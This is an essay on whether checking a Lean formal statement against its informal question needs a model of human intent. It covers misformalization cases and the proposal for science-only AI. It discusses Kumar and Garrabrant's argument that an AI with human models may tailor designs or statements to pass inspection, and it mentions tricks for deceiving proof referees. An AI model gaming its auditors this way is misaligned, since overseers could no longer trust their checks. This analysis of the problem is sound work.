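# Whether checking that a formal statement matches its question requires a model of human intent

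## Formal statements, proof checkers and AI without human models

A formal statement is a mathematical claim written in a language that a computer can check. Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants to verify proofs of such claims down to the basic rules of logic. This verification does not establish whether the formal statement expresses the question that people had in mind, which usually began as ordinary mathematical prose.

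Formalization means translating a question written in prose into a formal statement. A formal statement is faithful, or has fidelity, if it matches its question. A well-formed statement that does not match is a misformalization. AI systems now produce formal mathematics in bulk, which raises the question of whether they could also check it for misformalizations. The answer matters for AI safety because some researchers have proposed building AI for science and mathematics alone, with as little information about people as possible. If judging fidelity requires a model of what the asker meant, such a system could prove theorems but could not tell whether they matched the questions asked.

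Formal proof is much older than the AI systems that now write it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, people transcribed proofs into formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is in Lean, now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

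Nobody is going to read 13 million lines of proof. The part that a person can still hope to read is the statement.

### Statement and proof

Mathematicians use "theorem" both for a claim and for a claim together with its proof, but Lean separates the two. A user can define and name a statement without proving it, and Lean will accept the definition as long as its symbols fit together grammatically.

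Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave a two-line example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when the exponent n is 3 or more. Buzzard's code defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

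The mistake does no lasting harm here, because a false statement has no proof and Lean would reject every attempt at one. A misformalization that is too weak is more troublesome. If the code had covered only the exponent 4, a case Fermat proved himself, it would still compile and have a fairly short proof, which Lean would accept under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

Formal proofs that accompany papers do not always prove the papers' main theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed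 otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" will probably assume that the proof is of the paper's main theorem.

### What the kernel certifies

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program at the core of the system. Users usually write short commands, which larger programs expand into a complete proof in the kernel's minimal language. The kernel then determines what claim the proof establishes and checks that it matches the one the user wrote down. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the larger programs don't need to be trusted, because anything they get wrong fails at this last step. Likewise, a reader who doubts a proof found by an AI needs to trust only the kernel, however large and opaque the AI is. Because the kernel is small, other people can also write independent versions of it in other programming languages and check the same proof with those.

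When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists every axiom a proof uses, so extra assumptions and unfinished steps show up. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these checks can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

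The same manual recommends a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement and leaves the proof blank, and the other party submits a solution. A tool called comparator confirms that the two statements are identical, including every definition they rest on, and runs the proof through several kernels. This stops a prover from swapping the statement for an easier one. It doesn't help if the challenge file was wrong to begin with, and the manual lists the absence of human error in that file among the remaining assumptions. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also mentions ways to deceive a referee deliberately, such as altering a definition so deep in the imports that no referee will look at it, or using characters that resemble others on the screen.

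Kernels can also fail. The release note for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even under comparator. The bug came to light in July 2026, when an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed the kernel. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.) Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a reduced version of the bug, according to the account that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

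The fault in the Collatz "disproof" was in the proof, and the remedy was a better kernel, or several kernels written by different people. More kernels would not help with Buzzard's two-line Fermat example, because the fault is in the statement, which every kernel would interpret in the same way.

A Lean proof can also be checked for fidelity, meaning whether it follows the argument in the paper it accompanies. This matters to anyone who wants to know if the paper's own reasoning holds up, but any valid proof of a faithful statement is enough to show that the theorem is true. If the statement is unfaithful, even a valid proof may leave the original question unanswered.

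### Library defaults

Some traps are harder to spot than the inclusion of zero among the natural numbers, because Lean's operations return a value even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. Lean users call these defaults "junk values." According to the Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers*, 8 − 20 is 0 among natural numbers, 5 / 0 is 0, and the remainder of 5 on division by 0 is 5. The integral of a function that has no integral is also 0. The square root of a negative real number is some real number, and Buzzard remarked in the course notes *An introduction to the real numbers* that for all he knew the root of −1 was 37.

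The practice alarms newcomers. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, asked on the Lean forum whether somebody might divide by zero deep inside a long proof without Lean reporting an error. The developers who replied insisted that this cannot let a false proof through. The familiar trick proofs that 1 = 0 must cancel a divisor at some point, and they fail there because the theorem that permits cancelling requires a nonzero divisor. The developers keep the defaults for convenience, since the alternative is to prove for every division that the divisor is not zero. One developer invited Boldt to try writing 1 / (2/3 + 4/5) under that rule to see how painful it gets.

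They conceded the other half of Boldt's worry, that a reasonable-looking formula can mean something other than what a mathematician would take it to mean. Boldt's example was the rule for changing variables in an integral, which Lean states as an equation with no condition that the integrals exist. One side might be 0 because its integral does not exist, and the other because its integral equals 0. Sébastien Gouëzel agreed about the danger, and said that Mathlib guards against it with a neighbouring theorem that the function on one side has an integral exactly when the function on the other side does. A reader who saw only the equation would not know that this mismatch is ruled out.

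This kind of default could have made a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis false. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which has a value at every complex number except s = 1. It states that wherever ζ(s) = 0, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report that Loeffler's first formal version made the same claim for every s except the negative even integers. The mathematicians Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed a problem at s = 1. Lean has to give ζ(1) some value, and nobody had chosen one. If that value had turned out to be 0, s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been trivially false.

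Loeffler and Stoll then calculated the value at s = 1. Mathlib builds the zeta function in stages, one of which subtracts 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, and the final result is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This value is roughly −0.98, which is nonzero, so the original statement had been faithful, though by luck. Mathlib's current version adds the condition s ≠ 1 anyway. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces that version.

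That version was soon used. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately. The communities applied four tests that Buzzard had proposed: that the statement is correct, that the code compiles, that the code proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Computers checked the last three. Sutherland's log records 175,187 files compiled without error, and one independent kernel checked the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. As evidence that the statement is correct, the communities pointed out that the definition is part of Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. They cited no program for this test.

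The Riemann hypothesis is relatively easy to check, because Mathlib already had the zeta function and the statement itself is a single line. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. Checking that statement means checking those definitions too. Buzzard thinks even an expert may have to read thousands of lines just to learn what some theorems claim.

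### AI without human models

Buzzard and Ellenberg caught the problem at s = 1 because they knew that the zeta function has no value there. That sounds like knowledge of mathematics rather than of people, though it could also be described as knowing what number theorists mean by "the Riemann hypothesis." The difference matters in practice to anyone who wants to build a science-only AI, a system designed for science, mathematics or engineering and kept as far as possible from acquiring models of people.

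Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for research in this direction in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They observe that most proposals for safe advanced AI have the system learn what people want from their choices, statements or approval. They call what such systems learn "human models", a term that also covers models that imitate human thinking for other purposes. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available. Human models capture these procedures, which are only a proxy for what people would want on reflection.

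Their main argument is about auditing. In their example, a city must decide whether to build a mass transit system designed by an advanced AI. The designs look sensible in tests on made-up cities and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AI had no human model. An AI that has learned what people approve of may produce designs that suit the approval process. If such a design is bad, the inspectors will not notice, because the AI has fitted it to their judgment. If the AI has information only about transit, a design that looks good to people is better evidence of a good design. They compare this to an exam, where a score means more if the student studied the subject rather than past papers.

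Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the designs an AI might offer are good, and that good designs pass inspection 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. Then a design that passes is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If a human model raises the pass rate of bad designs to 80 percent, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, which is barely above the 50 percent the city could assume without an inspection.

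One objection is that an AI with a human model may also understand better what the city wants, and so produce fewer bad designs. If 90 percent of its designs are good, a design that passes the audit has about a 91 percent chance of being good, even with the lax pass rate. On these numbers, the human model does not reduce quality, but the audit adds only about one percentage point of confidence, so the city is relying almost entirely on the AI. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is strongest where people cannot yet trust, without checking, that 90 percent of the AI's designs are good.

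They admit that leaving out human models does not make an audit fully independent. If inspectors reject a strange design and the engineers then adjust the AI and try again, repeating this many times will favour systems whose faults get past inspection. They consider that pressure weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within every search for a design.

They also argue that a programming error, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, could do more damage in a system that carries detailed information about human preferences than in one that solves puzzles. Good psychological models make manipulation easier, and a system that cares about human values gives outsiders something to threaten. Detailed models of people might themselves have experiences that matter morally, or might contain agents with aims of their own, though they think human models add only a little to that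 last risk. They consider these reasons grounds for caution but not decisive.

The audit argument applies to formal statements as well as to transit. A reviewer judges a Lean statement by reading it, and the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks correct. An AI rewarded for its reviewers' approval might drift towards statements that look correct to them. An AI with no information about reviewers could still mishandle zero, but it could not tailor its mistakes to what reviewers overlook.

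Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes STEM AI, a design limited to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It is supposed to be safe because it does not model or think about humans at all. Hubinger objects that, for the same reason, it could not help align later AI systems with human wishes. It might even make matters worse by speeding up the technology for building advanced AI without making that AI any more likely to be safe. Hubinger suggests using the system for projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain in software, but doubts that this would help much.

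Kumar and Garrabrant describe a difficulty that arises before Hubinger's, when somebody gives the system a task. People mostly have vague aims, but a system without human models needs exact ones. If the point is to keep human models out, the vague task has to be made exact "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans." In 2019 they found it hard to see how to automate this step without modelling humans. They add that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, so the system may never be perfectly separated from information about humans.

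Their example of a task that is exact and independent of people is theorem proving, but it is exact only once the formal statement exists. Before that there is only a question in prose, and a person who formalized Fermat's question as Buzzard's two lines would have given the machine a different and impossible task.

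## What a formal statement can be faithful to

Someone who formalizes a question can try to match its literal text, meaning what the words express without any unstated convention. They can also read the text by field convention, adding what specialists take as understood. Or they can try to match the asker's intent, meaning what the asker wanted to know.

In a well-written question, the literal meaning, the conventional reading and the writer's intent agree, but they can easily differ. For example, the sentence "no cube is the sum of two cubes" is literally false, because 1³ = 1³ + 0³. A number theorist reads it as a claim about positive whole numbers, and under that convention it is Fermat's Last Theorem for the exponent 3. If the writer meant cubes but wrote "no square is the sum of two squares" by mistake, the sentence is false because 3² + 4² = 5². No convention will repair it, so a reader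 needs some evidence of what the writer meant.

### Sentence meaning and speaker's meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of this gap between words and intentions in *Meaning* (1957), which separates what a sign means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognize that intention. He compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the same thing. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he realized that someone was trying to tell him something.

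In *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Neale finds three things in Grice's work: what a sentence means, what a speaker said by uttering it on an occasion, and what the speaker meant by it. Sentence meaning corresponds to the literal text of a question, and what the speaker meant corresponds to the asker's intent. Field convention belongs to a community rather than to one occasion, so it has no exact counterpart in Neale's list and is closer to what Grice calls general usage.

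General usage matters because listeners assume by default that speakers mean what people normally convey with the same words. They need a good reason to think otherwise, such as learning that the speaker had forgotten the usual sense. If doubt remains, they look at the context, which tells them, for example, that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. They can also ask the speaker afterwards, but Grice thought that in a few very difficult cases, such as when a philosopher is asked to explain an unclear passage in their own work, the answer is "more like a decision" than a memory.

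Grice was sympathetic to the view that a sign's general meaning depends on what people mean by it on particular occasions, though he called the point controversial. If that view is right, field conventions are also facts about people's intentions. But the conventions are much easier to learn than one person's intentions, because a whole literature follows them.

### Three levels of misformalization

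*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. Many of the statements are open problems. The paper sorts misformalizations into three levels by the condition of the informal statement.

| Level | Informal statement | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accurate and explicit | *Syntactic:* the formalizer misses how Lean parses an expression. *Semantic:* the formalizer misses how Lean represents a type or an operation. *Misrepresentation:* the formalizer gets the content wrong, for example by dropping a condition or using the wrong quantifier. |
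| Underspecified | Accurate but lacking detail | *Implicit convention:* the source omits conditions that specialists would supply. |
| Source | Not as intended | *Reporting:* the statement changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo. *Mathematical:* the source contains a genuine mathematical error or is clearly not what its author intended. |

In a translation error, the source is sound, but the Lean statement doesn't match its literal text, its conventional reading or the asker's intent. If the source is underspecified, the Lean statement can match the literal text but not the question as specialists read it. If the source is wrong, the Lean statement can match both the text and its conventional reading, and miss only the asker's intent. Most of the errors the project has fixed are translation errors. For a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject, these are the easiest to fix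 and source errors are the hardest.

Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem contains a semantic error because it doesn't account for Lean's natural numbers including zero. The collection had a similar error in its definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean code required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. A misrepresentation error affected a problem of Paul Erdős, number 944 in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue. The problem is whether a certain kind of graph exists for every choice of two numbers, but the Lean version fixed the graph's set of points in advance instead of letting it vary with the numbers.

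**Misplaced brackets.** Erdős problem 1054 defines f(n) as the smallest whole number m such that the k smallest divisors of m add up to n, for some k. For instance, f(7) = 4, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and no number below 4 works. The problem asks whether the ratio f(n)/n becomes arbitrarily large, which mathematicians write with a "limit superior", or limsup. An early Lean version had a bracket in the wrong place:

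- Intended: limsup ( f(n)/n ) = ∞
- Early version: limsup ( f(n)/n = ∞ )

The early version takes the limsup of the claims "f(n)/n is infinite", one for each n. Lean permits this because it orders claims, with false below true, and the limsup of a sequence of claims is true if infinitely many of them are true. The formal question is therefore whether f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n. A ratio of two positive whole numbers is never infinite, so the answer is no, for a reason unrelated to divisors. A person who knows Lean's grammar can find this mistake by comparing the code with the prose.

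Problem 58 on the Oxford mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It asks whether some member of A and some member of B must have a composite sum. The problem leaves "for sufficiently large N" unstated, and the first Lean version made the claim for every N ≥ 1, which is false. At N = 1 both sets are {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The claim also fails at N = 4, where the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} have only the sums 3, 5 and 7.

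These counterexamples do not answer Green's question. Specialists understand that a question like this is about large N, so Green did not need to say so. The first formal version began "for all N ≥ 1", and the corrected version begins "there is an N₀ such that, for all N ≥ N₀". Someone who compared the first version only with Green's words would have found no error.

Some conventions apply only on a single website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 problems from Bloom's catalogue. They had not given it the site's definitions, and it often used another valid sense of a technical term. In number theory, for example, "convolution" can mean either of two operations.

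**A missing bound.** The source of Erdős problem 728 asks whether, for all positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n that satisfy these conditions:

- a > εn and b > εn
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!
- a + b > n + C log n

As written, the question is trivial. If ε is less than 1, a = b = n works once n is large enough. The divisibility condition then requires only that n! n! divide itself (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), and 2n exceeds n + C log n for large n. If ε is 1 or more, n = 1 and b = a + 1 work for any whole number a above ε.

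According to *Formal Conjectures*, the source left out an upper bound on a + b and the requirement that ε be small. The corrected version requires n + C log n < a + b < n + C′ log n, for every C′ greater than C. The upper bound rules out a = b = n for large n, because n grows faster than any multiple of log n.

Number theorists do not routinely read an upper bound into a question that states only a lower one, so a reader would not have inferred the upper bound from convention. The trivial solution was a good reason to think that Erdős meant something else, but it did not determine what he meant. An upper bound of n + √n would also have excluded a = b = n for large n, but the resulting problem would have been different.

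The level of an error can depend on which document counts as the source. Bloom's site stated Erdős problem 128 with "subgraph" where it needs "induced subgraph", a part of a graph that keeps every line between the points chosen. Without "induced", the problem is trivial. *Formal Conjectures* classes the omission as an implicit convention, but says it might be a reporting error, since Erdős's 1993 paper includes the word. In problem 918, one of Erdős's papers has "equal to" where it should have "at most", the wording he and András Hajnal had used a year earlier.

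### A flawed question that looks sound

The mistake in problem 728 was noticeable because the solution was too easy, but problem 75 had no such sign. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. An independent set is a set of points with no lines between them.

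Bloom's site listed problem 75 as the question of whether some graph needs ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) even though its finite parts contain large independent sets. Specifically, for every ε > 0, if n is large enough, every part with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points.

Aletheia proved that such a graph exists, using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem provides graphs that need ℵ₁ colours but whose finite parts need very few. In the graph Aletheia chose, a part with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Points of the same colour form an independent set, so the part contains an independent set of at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) points. For large n, that is more than n^(1−ε).

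Feng and colleagues judged this a correct solution to a non-trivial problem. After consulting outside experts, they learned that Erdős had intended a different problem. Bloom's site had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in another 1995 paper.

The flawed wording did not limit the size of the graph. Feng and colleagues show this with a stronger form of the problem, which asks for independent sets containing a fixed fraction of the n points. The corrected version requires the whole graph to have ℵ₁ points as well as needing ℵ₁ colours. Another of their AI models had solved the version without that condition. The researchers repaired its proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. The graph in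 the proof has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is more than ℵ₁, so the proof does not settle the corrected question.

A Lean statement of the flawed 1995 wording could match every word of it and follow every convention of graph theory, yet still miss the question Erdős meant. He died in 1996, so nobody could ask him. His other papers gave the real question, but it took people who knew the subject to recognize that.

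### The Navier–Stokes problem with and without a force

With problem 75, the author's other papers overruled the text. The Navier–Stokes prize problem is harder to judge because its official text is careful and explicit, yet differs from the question that many specialists had in mind. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity, f is an outside force such as gravity, and div u = 0 means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether smooth solutions always exist. In the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022 version), Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that, when f is zero, every smooth starting velocity that dies away quickly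 at large distances leads to a solution that stays smooth forever, with bounded energy. Statement C is that for some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force f, no such solution exists. B and D are the versions of A and C for a fluid whose motion is periodic in space. Fefferman offered the choice to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while "retaining the heart of the problem."

C is not the negation of A. If A is false, some fluid breaks down with no force, and C follows because zero counts as a smooth force. But A and C could both be true. Fluids might always stay smooth with no force, even though a well-chosen force could make one break down.

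Requiring f to be smooth prevents the easy trick of writing down a velocity that becomes infinite, putting it into the equation, and defining f as whatever balances the two sides. That force will generally become infinite too, so Fefferman's conditions exclude it.

In September 2026 OpenAI proved C and D. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force and reaches unbounded speeds in a finite time (a "blowup") while its energy stays finite. OpenAI stated that this resolves the prize problem, though it does not intend to claim the prize. It used the Lean statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection instead of writing its own, and changed only technical matters such as imports and notation. But a statement that matches C exactly can still miss what mathematicians wanted to know, if their question was about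 fluids with no force.

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave out the force when they write the problem, assuming that a blowup would be the same with or without it. The magazine concluded that the problem was solved as written but not as many experts imagine it, and expected some mathematicians to call the force a loophole. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture that Javier Gómez-Serrano gave before OpenAI's result, poses the question in terms of the starting velocity alone. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), which Terence Tao wrote the day before OpenAI's announcement, treats a blowup with a smooth force and a blowup without one as separate goals. Tao reported that experts expected the forced case to be possible, and thought that it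 "should even be possible" to do without the force. OpenAI also treats the two as different results when it discusses the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

Fefferman, however, accepted the forced result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes him as "thrilled that the problem was solved." The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also called the result a solution to the millennium problem, but added only that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved."

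Fefferman explained to Quanta Magazine why the official problem excludes walls. If a fluid has a boundary, a singularity might come from the fluid's contact with it, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff." A sceptic could apply the same reasoning to forces, since an outside force is no more part of the fluid than a wall is. The best answer is in OpenAI's account of the proof. The force helps to arrange the blowup, but it stays smooth and finite throughout, while the terms that describe the fluid's own motion grow without limit and almost cancel.

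Grice's work suggests separating what a speaker means from the further effects they hope will follow. He limited meaning to the speaker's primary intention, which is to produce an effect in listeners by getting them to recognize that intention. Fefferman asked for a proof of one of four statements, and OpenAI supplied proofs of two. If the further purpose was to learn whether a fluid can break down without an external force, a blowup that relied on one left that open. On balance, the forced result answered the official question, and Fefferman agrees, but it did not answer the version without a force that many specialists had in mind.

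On November 20, 2026, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had settled that version by proving a blowup with no force, with heavy use of AI. For the roughly ten weeks it had stayed open, whether mathematicians had solved the Navier–Stokes problem depended on which question a person meant.

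### Who means what by fidelity

People who disagree about whether a formal statement is faithful are sometimes comparing it with different things. OpenAI compared its theorem with the literal official text, which contains C and D. The experts Scientific American had in mind compared it with the question as their field usually puts it. Fefferman spoke with authority as the text's author, but the Clay Institute posed the problem, and one mathematician's reaction does not establish what an institution wanted.

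The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on field convention to certify the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Their experts checked it against the zeta function as number theorists define it today, and did not need evidence of what Riemann meant in 1859. Feng and colleagues considered the asker's intent. They called a solution "technically correct" if it was valid under some reading of the problem, and "meaningfully correct" only if it solved the problem Erdős intended. Kumar and Garrabrant are also concerned with intent, and describe the difficulty of turning someone's vague aim into an exact task.

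According to Quanta Magazine, humans must check that a Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians "set out to prove." This phrase describes the solver's intention, which may differ from the asker's. OpenAI assigned some of its AI agents to C and D, so their proof passes this test whether or not C was the question specialists cared about.

*Formal Conjectures* defines fidelity by the intended statement, but some of its routine checks rely on the written one. Its reviewers have language models compare each Lean statement with the informal source. This can expose a misplaced bracket. But a Lean statement that copied problem 728 exactly, including its missing bound, would pass unless the model or a reviewer also checked whether Erdős could have meant something so easy.

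## Questions whose meaning was not settled when they were asked

Checking a formal statement against the asker's intent assumes that the asker had something exact in mind. Erdős did for problem 75, and his other papers show what it was. But some questions contain a word that nobody, including the asker, has defined precisely enough to decide every case, and a formal statement has to decide them all. Evidence about what the asker wanted may rule out some formal versions but still leave several.

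### Explication

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work "explication," by which he meant replacing a vague concept with an exact one. One of his examples is "fish." People once counted whales as fish because whales live in water. Zoologists then adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. They did so because they could state more general truths with it, not because they had discovered that the everyday word excluded whales all along.

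Carnap gave four criteria for judging an explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to apply in most cases where people used the old word. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which in mathematics means it appears in many theorems. It should also be as simple as the other criteria allow. Since the old concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, and that people can ask only whether it is satisfactory and whether another would be better.

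Intent still matters at the start. Carnap wanted people to explain informally which sense of a word they meant before they tried to make it exact. Someone who asks for an explication of "salt" can say whether they mean table salt or the chemist's whole class of salts. Several exact concepts may still fit that answer. Of Carnap's four criteria, only similarity compares those concepts with what the asker had in mind.

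### Squeezing arguments

Some informal concepts leave much less freedom than "fish." The logician Peter Smith observes in *Squeezing arguments* (2010) that people learn many concepts from rough explanations and a few examples, yet for some of these concepts it seems settled exactly which things they apply to. Georg Kreisel had already found a way to show this in "Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs" (1967). *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies that paper as the standard source for what philosophers now call the squeezing argument.

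Kreisel's example was logical validity. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever objects it is about. Kreisel considered sentences of first-order logic, which uses words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some", and in which "every" covers individual objects but not properties. He compared informal validity with two formal conditions:

- D: the sentence has a derivation in a standard system of axioms and rules.
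- V: the sentence is true in every set-theoretic structure, meaning every set of objects together with an interpretation of the sentence's non-logical words.

The argument has three steps.

1. If a sentence satisfies D, it is valid. The axioms are plainly valid, and the rules never lead from valid sentences to an invalid one.
2. If a sentence is valid, it satisfies V. A valid sentence is true under every interpretation, so it is true in every set-theoretic structure.
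3. If a sentence satisfies V, it satisfies D. This is the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved around 1930.

D therefore implies validity, validity implies V, and V implies D, so all three apply to exactly the same sentences.

The sentence "if there is one person whom everyone loves, then everyone loves someone" has a short derivation, so by step 1 it is valid. Its converse, "if everyone loves someone, then there is one person whom everyone loves", is false in a structure of two people who each love only themselves, so by step 2 it is not valid. Every first-order sentence has either a derivation or a counterexample, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

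The argument also settles a doubt about whether every sentence that satisfies V is valid. The collection of all sets is too large to be a set, so a sentence might be true in every set-theoretic structure but false when "every" covers all sets. This cannot happen, because a sentence that satisfies V has a derivation (step 3), and a sentence with a derivation is true under every interpretation, however large (step 1).

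A proof assistant could check step 3, but steps 1 and 2 connect formal conditions to a notion that has no formal definition. Heck (2015), in *The squeezing argument in Frege*, says such arguments need one condition that is uncontroversially necessary and another that is uncontroversially sufficient. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, later told Heck on a mailing list that only the reasoning about the formal notions is mathematical. To conclude anything about the informal concept, a person has to affirm that the formal conditions enclose it.

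Some logicians would reject step 1. Standard logic derives any sentence from a contradiction, so "if it is raining and not raining, the moon is made of cheese" satisfies D. These logicians deny that such a sentence is valid, because its two halves have nothing to do with each other. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* goes further, arguing that squeezing arguments do not single out one informal notion of validity.

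The theorem can also be missing. In second-order logic, where "every" may cover properties as well as objects, no workable system of axioms and rules derives all the sentences that satisfy V. Some sentences therefore satisfy V but not D, and the argument does not determine which of them are valid.

When a squeezing argument works, people have much less to judge. They need to agree that the axioms are valid and that the counterexamples are genuine, but they don't need to know what any particular speaker had in mind.

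### Open texture and computability

In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the possibility that existing usage of an everyday concept will not decide some unforeseen case. For example, an animal might look and behave like a cat but then grow to a gigantic size. Past speakers never considered whether such an animal would be a cat, so there is no intention of theirs to recover.

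Waismann was writing about empirical concepts, which he contrasted with mathematical ones. Stewart Shapiro extended the idea to mathematics in "Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture" (2006), with computability as the main example. Before the 1930s, mathematicians called a function computable if a person could work out its values by following rules. Shapiro argued that this usage had not settled whether a function still counts if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe, or more paper than exists. The definitions that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 ignore such limits. In Shapiro's view, mathematicians made the concept sharper as they worked on it.

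In another case, the answer depends on using the modern definition of computability. Let f(n) be 1 if the decimal digits of π contain a run of at least n sevens, and 0 otherwise. If there are runs of every length, f(n) is always 1. If the longest run has some length L, f(n) is 1 for n up to L and 0 for larger n. Either way, a simple procedure gives every value of f, so f is computable by Turing's definition, even if nobody can tell which procedure is correct. A person who wanted a method they could actually use might not agree that f is computable.

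Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, argues that Church's definition can, in a sense, be proved correct informally, though he admits that few others hold this view. The proof is a squeezing argument. Everything a Turing machine can compute is plainly computable. In the other direction, a step-by-step procedure with a finite set of rules can change only a limited part of its working at each step. In the 1950s, Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described a very general class of machines that arguably covers every such procedure, and these machines compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot.

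Shapiro and Smith disagree mainly about how much was settled before the squeezing argument. Its premises describe a procedure that follows finite rules with no limit on time or paper. For people who accept that description, the argument is convincing and the extension of "computable" is settled. But a mathematician in 1930 could have required a time limit without misusing the word. Mathematicians adopted Turing's definition because it was fruitful. Fruitfulness is Carnap's reason for choosing an explication, but it is not evidence of what earlier mathematicians had meant.

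### Erdős problem 978

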